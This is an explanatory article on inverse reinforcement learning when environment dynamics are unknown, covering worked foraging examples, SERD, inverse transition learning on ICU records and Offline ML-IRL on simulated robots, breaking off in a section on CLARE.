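# Learning dynamics and rewards together from demonstrations with neural networks, and the problem of interpretability

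## What does it mean to learn an environment's dynamics and an agent's reward from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it did. The agent may be a taxi driver, a worm or a cancer cell. The record consists of demonstrations, which are sequences of situations and the actions the agent took in them. Most IRL methods also need a description of how the environment responds to each action. When none is available, researchers have to estimate it too, often from the same demonstrations, and some use neural networks for both estimates.

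Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward that would explain a given behaviour. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that produces high reward.

### A foraging animal in numbers

An animal may have to choose between feeding in a poor patch and a rich one. In *Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics* (2026), macaques faced a laboratory version of this choice, with three patches on the walls of a hexagonal arena. Juice became available at a fast average rate in one patch, a medium rate in another and a slow rate in the third. The standard mathematical model for such a situation is the Markov decision process.

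A state is the agent's situation at one moment, here the patch it is in. An action is something the agent can do in that state, here either stay and eat or cross to the other patch. The dynamics, or transition function, $T(s'|s,a)$, give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives how much the agent gains by taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the example, suppose that staying always keeps the animal in its current patch and that crossing succeeds eight times in ten. Eating for one step gives a reward of 1 in the poor patch and 2 in the rich one, and crossing gives 0.

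"Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next. For the macaques, the chance that juice was waiting at a patch rose with the time since the animal's last press there, so a model of the task has to include that elapsed time in the state, along with the animal's location.

A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. An animal that cared only about the next mouthful would have no reason to leave the poor patch, since it would miss a meal while crossing. The model therefore counts future rewards too, but multiplies them by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The value function $V(s)$ is the total discounted future reward the agent can expect from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same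 total if it takes action $a$ first.

Two equations tie these quantities together. The Bellman equation is

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to. The dynamics supply the weights in that average. The soft-optimal policy is

$$\pi(a|s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$$

In words, the agent takes an action with a probability that grows exponentially with its worth, so it favours better actions without always choosing the best. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive both equations from the assumption that the agent maximises reward plus an "entropy bonus" for randomising between actions. The probabilities have to add up to one, which forces $V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$, a kind of softened maximum. (Many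 textbooks define $V$ as the plain average of $Q$ under the policy. With that definition the exponential formula would need a separate normalising term.)

Solving the equations for the two patches, at $\gamma = 0.9$, gives these figures:

| State | Action | Reward | Leads to | $Q$ | Probability of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Stay | 1 | Poor | 17.70 | 0.43 |
| Poor | Cross | 0 | Rich (0.8) or poor (0.2) | 18.00 | 0.57 |
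| Rich | Stay | 2 | Rich | 20.33 | 0.96 |
| Rich | Cross | 0 | Poor (0.8) or rich (0.2) | 17.02 | 0.04 |

The poor patch has a value of 18.55 and the rich patch 20.36. The second value is slightly above 20, the total reward for eating in the rich patch forever, because the softened maximum also includes the entropy bonus.

It is worth tracing where the 57 per cent comes from, because IRL runs back along the same path. By the policy equation, the logarithm of the odds of crossing against staying equals the gap between the two $Q$ values. By the Bellman equation, that gap is

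$$(0 - 1) + 0.9 \times 0.8 \times (20.36 - 18.55) \approx 0.30$$

The animal gives up a meal, and gets in exchange the prospect of better feeding, multiplied by the chance of arriving.

### From behaviour back to reward

An observer with a long enough record can find the 0.30 by counting how often the animal crosses. The rewards are unknown. The 0.8 describes the dynamics, which early work on IRL took as given. Slides from McGill University (2024) state the classic question as "Given π* and T, can we recover R?"

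Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem in this form in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They had two motives, quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026): reward-seeking might serve as a model of how animals and humans learn, and an inferred reward could help engineers build an agent that behaves well in the same domain. Researchers still pursue the scientific motive. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used data from mice wandering an arena with no explicit reward, and the average reward inferred from their movements had a correlation of around 0.3 with their measured dopamine levels.

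For a finite set of states, and an expert whose chosen action everywhere carries the label $a_1$, Ng and Russell proved that the expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

$P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $R$ is the list of rewards by state. The inverse matrix times $R$ gives the value of each state under the expert's policy, and the bracket in front compares where the expert's action leads with where the alternative leads. The condition therefore holds when no alternative action, in any state, leads on average to higher-value states than the expert's action does. Everything in the condition except $R$ is dynamics or discounting, so an observer who doesn't know the dynamics cannot write it down.

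The condition also has some trivial solutions. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) points out, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell used heuristics to choose among the solutions, preferring rewards that make the expert's action better than the next best by a wide margin and rewards that are zero in most states.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the heuristics with a probability model. Among all distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's average behaviour, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preferences beyond what the match requires. In a deterministic environment, a path's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward. They tested the model on more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi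 drivers in Pittsburgh. The reward of a route was a weighted sum of 22 features they had picked, such as miles of each road type and numbers of left turns. On trips outside the training set, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's real one, compared with 72.4 per cent for a baseline that picked the fastest route.

A road map supplies the dynamics here, so no one had to learn them. The model had over 300,000 road segments as states, and a driver who turns left ends up in the street on the left.

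Ziebart later extended the idea to environments that involve chance, under the name maximum causal entropy IRL. Gleave and Toyer describe the algorithm as a loop. It starts with a guess at the reward, solves the two equations above for the policy, computes where that policy would take the agent, and adjusts the reward to bring those paths closer to the demonstrated ones. Each pass uses the dynamics twice, first to solve for the policy and then to roll it forward.

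### Cells, animals and patients

In *FP-IRL*, Huang, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) studied 1,332 migrating cancer cells over 361 time steps as a chemical attractant drew them to one side. They defined a cell's state as its horizontal and vertical velocity, and its action as its levels of ERK and Akt, two signalling enzymes. No theory gives the transition function for these cells, which is the probability that a cell with a given velocity and given levels of ERK and Akt will have some other velocity a moment later. The paper's revised abstract, posted in October 2025, still describes most IRL methods as needing this function to be either given or estimated beforehand.

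One way around this gap is to write the dynamics by hand. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, did this for the worm *C. elegans* on a plate with a temperature gradient. They defined the state as the temperature a worm feels and how fast that temperature is changing, and left out its position on the plate, which a worm has no way of knowing. They assumed that a worm that isn't steering keeps moving in roughly the same direction, with some random noise. The inferred values showed that fed worms used both temperature and its rate of change, while starved worms used only temperature. This result depends on the assumption about unsteered movement, because the model infers values from how the worms' actual movement differs from it. A different assumption would give different values for the same tracks.

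In medicine, the demonstrator is the clinician and the environment is the patient's body. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) names clinical decision-making as a use for IRL from a fixed, finite set of demonstrations. Researchers can't return a patient to an earlier state to see what another drug would have done, and it would be unethical to treat patients at random to fill gaps in a dataset.

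Several researchers therefore dropped the assumption of known dynamics. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* extended the probabilistic approach to unknown dynamics. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, fitted the reward and the dynamics in a single optimisation.

### True dynamics and believed dynamics

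So far "dynamics" has covered two things that can come apart. The probability of a recorded sequence $\tau$ of states and actions is

$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

where $p_0$ is the probability of the starting state. The $T$ in this formula stands for the true dynamics, which decide where the animal actually ends up. The policy $\pi$ depends on dynamics as well, through the average in the Bellman equation, but an agent can only take that average over what it expects to happen. Those expectations are its believed dynamics.

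Suppose the animal in the poor patch believes that one crossing in ten succeeds, when in fact eight in ten do. If we solve the equations again with the same rewards, the animal leaves 38 per cent of the time instead of 57 per cent. An observer who uses the true probability of 0.8 has to attribute this reluctance to the rewards, and will conclude that the food in the poor patch is better than it is, or that the animal dislikes walking.

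Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, point out that most earlier IRL methods assume the demonstrator's beliefs match reality, and infer the wrong reward when they do not. They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. The dynamics they recovered from the players' choices explained those choices better than the game's real physics did. To recover these dynamics, they used tasks whose rewards they already knew, which a biologist watching a cell does not have.

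Something similar seems to hold for foraging monkeys. In *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, the monkeys' choices depended on an internal estimate of how long they had been waiting, and recent reward alone did not explain them. The monkeys had to guess the true dynamics, which the experimenters knew exactly because they wrote the reward schedule.

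### What a neural network replaces

In the two-patch example, the reward function is a table of four numbers and the dynamics are a table of eight, so both are easy to read. Tables grow quickly, though. A grid with 17 points on each of four axes, the finest that Huang and colleagues used in their synthetic tests, has 83,521 entries. The taxi model used a weighted sum of features instead of a table, which is still readable but only as good as the features someone thought to include.

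A neural network can represent either the reward or the dynamics. It is a flexible function with many parameters, or weights, which training adjusts gradually until the outputs fit the data. A reward network takes in a state and an action and returns a number. A dynamics network takes in the same pair and predicts the next state, or gives a probability for each possible one. The two equations stay the same. Gleave and Toyer note that with a non-linear reward the method loses its original maximum-entropy justification, although it still appears to work well in practice.

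The networks need not be large. *Implementation of reinforcement learning in chemical reaction networks* (2026) uses a two-layer network to model the policy of organisms that steer by light. It fits this network and a model of the organisms' movement together to 26 recorded trajectories, then recovers the reward using inverse reinforcement learning.

A neural network returns an output for any input, including states that nobody observed, for which a table has no entry. In the introduction to their 2023 paper, Huang and colleagues raised two complaints, the first being that dynamics learned from observations alone are often very hard to generalise to states and actions away from the training samples, especially when the problem has many dimensions and the data are scarce and noisy. They were criticising any purely empirical transition function, whether or not a neural network represents it.

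Huang and colleagues also object that recent IRL algorithms for unknown dynamics rely on deep learning, and that the lack of interpretability in deep models "can translate to a similar shortfall in credibility". They regard both interpretability and credibility as centrally important in scientific applications, and they proposed constraining the estimates with an equation from physics instead. They later mention a further difficulty, which is that many more pairs of dynamics and reward can account for the same behaviour once the dynamics are unknown.

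## Why estimate the dynamics and the reward together?

When the dynamics are unknown, the simplest approach is two-stage estimation. A researcher counts how often each action led to each next state in the demonstrations, treats the resulting estimates as the true dynamics, and then infers the reward. But demonstrators mostly act sensibly, so their records contain very few of the actions they had reason to avoid. As a result, there is the least data on the transitions that would explain why they avoided those actions.

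*Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics in Inverse Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Herman, 2020) gives the example of a household robot. Its owner steers it to the couch several times, always going around a carpet because carpet slows the robot down. The robot therefore has no data about driving on carpet. If it assumes that all floors are alike, it cannot explain the detour as the fastest route, and it will conclude that its owner wants it to drive close to the walls and windows. Its error about the dynamics on carpet thus leads it to infer the wrong reward.

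### What a choice reveals about the environment

Herman and colleagues proposed joint estimation, which fits the reward and the dynamics at the same time, and called their method Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics (SERD). A demonstrator chooses actions partly for the effects it expects them to have, so its choices are evidence about the dynamics, in addition to the recorded transitions.

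The example of the foraging animal with two patches shows how much evidence choices can give about the dynamics. In 100 steps in the rich patch, the animal tries to cross about four times, which is too few to get a good estimate of how often crossing succeeds from the outcomes alone. But an observer who knows the rewards can infer that crossing usually succeeds from how rarely the animal tries, without checking where any attempt ended. If crossings out of the rich patch always failed, the animal would lose one meal per attempt and nothing else. The log-odds of trying to cross would then be −2, and the animal would try about 12 times in 100 steps. It tries less often than that because a successful crossing leaves it in the worse patch.

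That inference borrowed the rewards, though, and an animal that hated walking would also cross rarely. SERD has to get the rewards out of the same choices. What helps in practice is that its models share numbers between states: if one table describes movement in every patch of forest, then every choice near a forest bears on that table. (Whether any amount of data could separate wants from expectations in general is a harder question.)

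### The likelihood

SERD has three sets of parameters to find. The reward weights are $\theta_R$, the parameters of the demonstrator's believed dynamics are $\theta_B$, and those of the true dynamics are $\theta_T$. The method looks for the values that make the recorded demonstrations most probable. Taking the logarithm of the probability of a recorded sequence turns its product into a sum, and over all demonstrations this gives

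$$L(\theta) = \sum_{\tau}\sum_t \Big[\log \pi(a_t|s_t;\theta_R,\theta_B) + \log T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t;\theta_T)\Big] + \text{const}$$

The first term scores the choices and depends on both the reward and the believed dynamics, because both enter the $Q$ values that determine the policy. The second term scores the observed transitions and depends only on the true dynamics. The constant covers the starting states, which none of the parameters affect.

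If the believed and true dynamics share no parameters, this sum splits into two separate problems. The second term then gives the true dynamics by counting, exactly as in two-stage estimation, and the choices provide information only about the demonstrator's beliefs. The choices can improve the estimate of the real environment only if the two sets of parameters are linked. Herman and colleagues linked them in the strongest way, by assuming that the demonstrator knows the true dynamics perfectly and setting $\theta_B = \theta_T$. Herman warns that this introduces a bias when the assumption is false. He suggests a penalty that would keep two separate models similar, but leaves it to future work.

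### The algorithm

The method climbs the likelihood by small steps:

1. Estimate the dynamics naively, by counting transitions and adding a few imaginary observations spread evenly over the possible outcomes. An action that nobody took starts with equal probabilities for all its outcomes. The reward weights start at random values.
2. Run soft value iteration. This means applying the Bellman equation and the softened maximum over and over, with the current reward and dynamics, until the $Q$ values stop changing. The soft-optimal policy follows from them directly.
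3. Compute the gradient of the $Q$ values, which is the amount by which each one would change if a parameter changed slightly.
4. Turn this into the gradient of the likelihood, move all the parameters a small step uphill, and return to step 2 until the estimates settle.

Step 3 is the paper's main technical contribution. For a parameter $\theta_i$, the gradient satisfies

$$\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial\theta_i} = \frac{\partial R(s,a)}{\partial\theta_i} + \gamma\sum_{s'}\frac{\partial T(s'|s,a)}{\partial\theta_i}V(s') + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\partial Q(s',a')}{\partial\theta_i}\right]$$

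Here $T$ is the believed dynamics. The first term is the parameter's effect on the action's immediate reward. The second is its effect on where the action is believed to lead, weighted by the value of those states. The third adds the same effects from later steps. The unknown gradient appears on both sides of the equation, as $Q$ does in the Bellman equation, and Herman and colleagues proved that repeated substitution always converges to a unique solution.

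The policy changes only when an action's $Q$ value changes by more or less than the average over all the actions in that state. If the demonstrators avoid the forest more than the current model predicts, the update can lower the reward for being in the forest, lower the estimated chance of getting through it, or do a little of both.

Solving for the gradient directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of state-action pairs, and each round of the iterative version takes time proportional to the square. The proofs assume finite sets of states and actions. The likelihood can also have several peaks, so gradient ascent may end on one that isn't the highest.

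### The satellite-map experiment

Herman and colleagues tested SERD on a satellite image divided into a 20 by 20 grid. A simulated agent could move north, east, south or west, or stay put. On open ground, a move succeeded with probability 0.8; otherwise the agent slipped to one side. In forest, a move succeeded with probability 0.3; otherwise the agent ended up at random in one of the other neighbouring cells or stayed where it was. The reward was a weighted sum of two features, the brightness of the image (which favours roads) and a marker for the goal, each with a true weight of 6. The agent had to weigh shortcuts through the forest against longer but more reliable routes over open ground.

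The learner had to recover the 2 reward weights and 45 transition parameters. The transition parameters come from nine tables of five outcomes each, with one table for each direction in each terrain and a shared one for staying.

The first baseline, maximum discounted causal entropy IRL, is Ziebart's causal entropy method adapted to tasks with no fixed end. It used the naive dynamics estimate without updating it, so comparing it with SERD isolates the benefit of correcting the dynamics. The second, relative entropy IRL, avoids solving for the policy at each step but needs extra samples from a non-expert demonstrator. No such samples existed, so Herman and colleagues generated some from the naive dynamics and an imitation of the expert.

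SERD gave the highest likelihood to new demonstrations from the true model, and needed far fewer training demonstrations to do so. Its estimate of the dynamics was also closer to the true dynamics than the naive estimate was, by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The advantage persisted when the team used the learned reward weights and dynamics to compute a new policy on a second map. In the dissertation's version of the experiment, Herman found that the gain in likelihood was statistically significant with more than 3 demonstrations on the first map and more than 12 on the second.

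These results are good, but the conditions were favorable. The demonstrations came from a soft-optimal policy and the simulated agent knew the true dynamics, both of which SERD assumes. SERD was also given the division into forest and open ground. The experiment shows that the agent's choices contain usable information about rarely seen transitions when the assumptions hold, but it provides little evidence about what happens when they don't.

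### When choices distort the dynamics

The dissertation partly fills this gap. One variant of SERD uses a different model of the demonstrator, who knows the optimal values but picks actions with some noise. At first this variant predicted the demonstrations better than the baselines did, but its estimated dynamics were less accurate and it did poorly on the second map. Herman traced the problem to the estimated transition tables for forest. Few demonstrations went through the forest, so the optimiser had adjusted those transition probabilities to fit the demonstrator's choices. Adding a penalty on overconfident transition tables fixed this.

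He also tried SERD on human demonstrations. People steered a simulated robot through a hallway full of simulated pedestrians who kept to the right, and the robot learned from up to 20 of these runs. SERD again predicted the held-out choices best, and its forecasts of the robot's arrival time were much closer to the simulated times than the baselines' were.

One tuning result suggests a drawback of joint estimation. Herman included a penalty that held the dynamics near the naive estimate. Over the range he tried, a stronger penalty always made the estimated dynamics more accurate, but with larger datasets it did not improve the prediction of people's choices. He suspects that people's choices do not quite follow the soft-optimal model. If so, fitting some of their departures from the model introduced errors into the estimated dynamics of the hallway.

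A toy problem in the dissertation may be the best argument for joint estimation. An expert in state 1 can take action $a$ or action $b$ but always takes $a$, which leads to state 2 with probability 2/3. This behaviour could mean that state 2 is better and $b$ is less likely to reach it, or that state 1 is better and $b$ is even more likely to leave it. SERD, run from different starting points, found both explanations. The two-stage baseline found only the first, because its naive estimate gave the unseen action a probability of 1/2 of reaching state 2, lower than the 2/3 for $a$. The inferred reward therefore depended on a default value for missing data, and nothing in the output would have alerted a user to this.

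### SERD contains no neural network

Huang and colleagues object that IRL methods that rely on deep learning are opaque, but SERD estimates unknown dynamics without deep learning. Benac, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2023), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings*, describe SERD as a gradient-based method for tabular problems, which are small enough to write out as tables. On the satellite map, the reward is linear in two features, and the dynamics are nine Boltzmann distributions, in which each outcome has a probability proportional to the exponential of one parameter. Anyone can print the 47 numbers and see how likely a northward move in the forest is to succeed.

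So the complaint about opacity does not apply to SERD, and joint estimation does not require an opaque model, though the complaint may still apply to the later neural versions. The complaint about generalisation does apply to SERD, even though it used no network. The faulty forest tables were as readable as correct ones would have been. Reading them helped Herman find the error only because he had written the simulation and knew what the tables should contain. A biologist with the same kind of table for a migrating cell would have nothing to compare it with.

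### Learning the dynamics when the reward is known

The joint problem gets easier if either the dynamics or the reward is already known. Ordinary IRL assumes the dynamics are known and estimates the reward, while the converse problem is to estimate the dynamics from a known reward. Golub, Chase and Yu (2013), in *Learning an internal dynamics model from control demonstration*, used a known reward to estimate what a monkey believed about a brain–machine interface, a device it controlled with its neural activity. Reddy and colleagues did the same for their Lunar Lander players. Others try to estimate the true dynamics and assume the demonstrator understands them well.

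Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, take this second approach with doctors in intensive care. They argue that clinicians can say reasonably well which outcomes are good, whereas the body's response to treatment is hard to specify even for an expert. They also doubt that the frequency of a treatment is a fine measure of its worth, since doctors often choose among similar drugs without ranking them. Their method, inverse transition learning (ITL), therefore looks only at which actions the experts took in a state and which they did not. It requires the estimated dynamics $T$ to satisfy two conditions:

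$$Q^*(s,a;T) - Q^*(s,a';T) \ge \epsilon \quad \text{if the experts took } a \text{ but not } a'$$

$$|Q^*(s,a;T) - Q^*(s,a';T)| \le \epsilon \quad \text{if they took both}$$

$Q^*$ is the value of an action followed by optimal behaviour under $T$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference in value that an expert would overlook. ITL searches for dynamics that meet every condition and are as close as possible to the counted frequencies. It holds the long-run values fixed, solves the resulting simpler problem, updates the values and repeats. A Bayesian version returns a range of dynamics that meet the conditions, which shows how uncertain the dynamics remain given the data.

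The medical data came from MIMIC-IV, a public archive of hospital records from Boston. Benac and colleagues selected 1,684 intensive-care admissions with low blood pressure, which yielded about 100,000 transitions. They sorted patients into 36 states by oxygenation, blood pressure, consciousness and creatinine (a marker of kidney function). The four actions were no treatment, a drug to raise blood pressure, intravenous fluid, or both. The reward fell by 10 points for each step of deterioration in oxygenation, blood pressure or creatinine. They counted an action as one the clinicians took in a given state if clinicians chose it at least 5 per cent of the time in that state.

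With $\epsilon = 5$, the policies computed from each estimate of the dynamics compared as follows. The SERD-style method in the table uses Herman's likelihood, but with the reward given:

| Method | States where the policy picks an action clinicians took | States where it picks the best action | Conditions violated | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 52% | 33% | 61 | not given |
| SERD-style likelihood | 56% | 31% | 47 | 118 s |
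| ITL | 100% | 51% | 0 | 2.2 s |
| Bayesian ITL | 100% | 49% | 0 | not given |

The 100 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the conditions guarantee it. Under any dynamics that satisfy them, the best action is always one the clinicians took. Nobody knows the true dynamics of these patients, so the reference policy also had to come from the clinicians' records. The table therefore measures agreement with clinicians. If they avoid a treatment out of habit, ITL will estimate dynamics in which that treatment works badly.

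The SERD-style method also looks unstable. When Benac and colleagues repeated the comparison with $\epsilon$ at 10 and 15, the method's score in the first column went from 56 to 68 to 43 per cent, while counting stayed at 52. The likelihood doesn't contain $\epsilon$, so the swings probably come from the optimiser stopping at different local maxima. In one patient state, clinicians never gave fluid alone, yet the method predicted with certainty which state would follow that treatment. More sensibly, ITL stayed close to uniform and spread its prediction over several states in which blood pressure and creatinine held steady or improved.

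The simulated tests are a better check on the accuracy of the learned dynamics, because the true dynamics are known. In ten random worlds of 15 states each, the SERD-style dynamics were no closer to the truth than plain counting (a total variation distance of 111.1 for both), while ITL reached 102.0. The SERD-style policy still chose a near-optimal action in 54 per cent of states, against 43 per cent for counting and 76 per cent for ITL. Both methods therefore improved decisions much more than they improved the accuracy of the dynamics. ITL had an advantage because the experts behaved as it assumes. The random worlds also had no shared terrain types, so a choice in one state revealed little about the dynamics elsewhere, which may be why SERD's gains on the satellite map did not recur.

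Benac and colleagues also extended ITL to learn the reward jointly with the dynamics. On a small grid, the resulting policies scored an average of 115.4 over 20 datasets, compared with 115.7 when the method was given the true reward. But the search started from a reward of 10 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The true reward was also 10 at the goal, with penalties elsewhere, so the starting reward already identified the agent's goal.

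## How do neural networks learn the dynamics first and the reward second?

SERD and ITL store the dynamics in tables, which is practical for 36 patient states. A robot's state is a list of joint angles and velocities, and the robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so its dynamics can't be estimated by counting transitions. A neural network can instead predict the next state from similar examples. Most researchers who use networks this way still estimate in two stages. They train a dynamics network in place of the table of counts, then freeze it and learn the reward.

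Offline ML-IRL, an algorithm Zeng and colleagues developed in 2023, is a clear example of this approach. "ML" stands for maximum likelihood, and "offline" means the algorithm learns from stored data without acting in the environment. They tested it on three simulated robots that must run forwards: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the flat, two-legged HalfCheetah.

### Two datasets of very different sizes

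Offline ML-IRL learns the dynamics from one dataset and the reward from another. The transition data come from D4RL, a public benchmark collection, and record which state followed each action. Zeng and colleagues used three versions for each robot:

- "Medium" contains a million transitions from a policy of middling skill.
- "Medium-replay" contains everything a policy tried while it was learning, up to a set level of performance.
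- "Medium-expert" adds a million transitions from an expert-level policy.

D4RL also records rewards, but the researchers hid them from the algorithm. For the expert data, they trained a separate policy to expert level and recorded one, five or ten runs of 1,000 steps each. The main comparison used five runs, so the medium dataset had 200 times as many steps as the expert dataset.

Sensible demonstrators leave no record of the actions they avoid. The large dataset helps because a mediocre policy makes mistakes that an expert wouldn't, and the dynamics network can learn from them. But this requires recordings of a less skilled agent in the same environment, which a biologist with only one film of migrating cells doesn't have.

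### Fitting the dynamics

The dynamics model is an ensemble of networks trained separately on the same data. Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state, with a mean $\mu_i(s,a)$ for its best guess and a covariance $\Sigma_i(s,a)$ for the spread around it. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded next states as probable as possible.

The spread also provides a warning about unreliable predictions. One version of the penalty is

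$$U(s,a) = -\max_i \lVert \Sigma_i(s,a)\rVert_F$$

where the norm condenses a covariance matrix into a single number for its overall size. The penalty is therefore set by whichever network predicts the widest spread. Another common version measures how much the networks disagree with each other.

In the second stage, the algorithm adds $U$ to the reward, so that an imagined agent loses reward for going where the predictions are unreliable. Without such a penalty, the agent could exploit the model's errors. For example, if the network wrongly predicted that a robot could speed up by falling on its face, the agent would learn to fall.

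### Fitting the reward

The reward model is a three-layer network. For any setting $\theta$ of its weights, there is a soft-optimal policy in the learned environment, with

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + U(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}[V_\theta(s')]$$

This is the Bellman equation from before, with the learned dynamics $\hat T$ in place of the true ones and the penalty added. Zeng and colleagues look for the reward whose soft-optimal policy makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. They show that this likelihood equals a simpler quantity plus an error term, which is small if the learned dynamics are accurate in the situations the expert visits. They drop the error term and maximise the rest:

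$$\hat L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t)+U(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big]$$

The first part is the total reward the expert collected in the recorded runs. The second is the total an ideal agent could expect in the learned environment from the same starting states. A reward scores well if the expert's total is close to the ideal agent's.

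To improve the reward, the algorithm needs the gradient of this expression. The penalty drops out of the first part because it doesn't depend on $\theta$. In the second part, the policy is already optimal, so a slight change to it leaves the value unchanged to first order and only the direct change in the reward counts. The result is

$$\nabla\hat L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{imagined}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

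Each update raises the reward along the expert's trajectories and lowers it along the imagined ones. If the reward were a table with an entry for each state and action, an entry would rise if the expert took that action in that state more often than the imagined agent did, and fall if the expert took it less often. The size of the change would depend on the difference in frequency, with later visits counting for less. A network's weights affect many states at once, so each update also changes the reward in states that neither the expert nor the imagined agent visited.

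The dynamics model influences the reward through the imagined trajectories. If it wrongly predicts that a careless gait is fast and safe, the imagined agent will adopt that gait, and the algorithm will lower the reward for it, as if the expert disliked running that way. Herman's household robot made the same kind of mistake about the carpet.

Training repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy under the current reward and penalty, using 20 imagined episodes of an existing offline algorithm called MOPO.
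2. Pick one recorded expert run and generate one imagined run with the new policy.
3. Move the reward weights a small step in the direction given by the difference between the two runs.

The policy is never fully optimal for the current reward, but it stays close because the reward changes in small steps. Zeng and colleagues proved that the loop approaches a point where the gradient of $\hat L$ is zero. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, any such point is a global maximum. Their experiments used a neural network for the reward, so the global-maximum guarantee doesn't cover them.

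Economists used this two-stage structure long before neural networks became common in the field. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes Offline ML-IRL as essentially a neural version of the Hotz–Miller estimator with an added caution penalty. The Hotz–Miller estimator is an econometric method for inferring people's preferences from sequences of choices. On this reading, the penalty is a separate part that researchers could also add to other estimators.

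### The 2023 results

Zeng and colleagues measured the average total of the simulator's true reward that each learned policy earned. They compared Offline ML-IRL with two imitation methods that infer no explicit reward. Behaviour cloning learns to predict the expert's action in each state, and ValueDICE tries to match how often the expert visits each state and takes each action. They also included CLARE, another two-stage method. With five expert runs, the averages over six repetitions were:

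| Robot | Transition data | Offline ML-IRL | Behaviour cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Medium | 2,453 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,015 | 3,512 |
| Hopper | Medium-replay | 3,046 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 2,888 | 3,512 |
| Hopper | Medium-expert | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,350 | 3,512 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium | 7,641 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 841 | 12,175 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium-replay | 9,237 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 437 | 12,175 |
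| HalfCheetah | Medium-expert | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 623 | 12,175 |
| Walker2d | Medium | 3,989 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 237 | 5,384 |
| Walker2d | Medium-replay | 3,995 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 292 | 5,384 |
| Walker2d | Medium-expert | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 960 | 5,384 |

The imitation scores repeat because those methods used only the expert runs. Offline ML-IRL had up to two million extra transitions to learn from, so the comparison is somewhat uneven.

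The HalfCheetah rows show how much the dynamics data matter. The expert runs were the same in all three, but the score rose from 7,641 to 11,231 as the transition data changed. The best score came from the dataset that contained expert-level movement, so the dynamics model had seen the situations the expert gets into.

On Hopper with medium data, Offline ML-IRL ranked last of four methods. Results varied widely between repetitions (a standard deviation of 717), so the exact ranking is unreliable, but the extra million transitions gave it no advantage there. With ten expert runs, ValueDICE scored 3,443 on Hopper and beat Offline ML-IRL on all three datasets. With only one run, behaviour cloning fell to 844 on Hopper, while Offline ML-IRL still scored 3,366 with medium-expert data. Learning the dynamics separately seems to help most when expert data are scarce and the other data cover the expert's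 situations well.

Zeng and colleagues also tested the learned reward on different data. They used the reward network trained with medium-expert data to label every transition in the medium-replay set, then trained a new policy on those labels. The new policy did about as well as one trained by running the whole method on the medium-replay data. This shows that the reward can guide new training for the same robot, though a high score alone doesn't establish that it is the reward the expert had.

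### Why CLARE did badly

*CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also trains an ensemble of Gaussian networks first, then alternates between updating the policy and the reward. It puts the caution into the reward itself, by lowering the reward along simulated trajectories and raising it on recorded data, with a separate weight for each recorded step.

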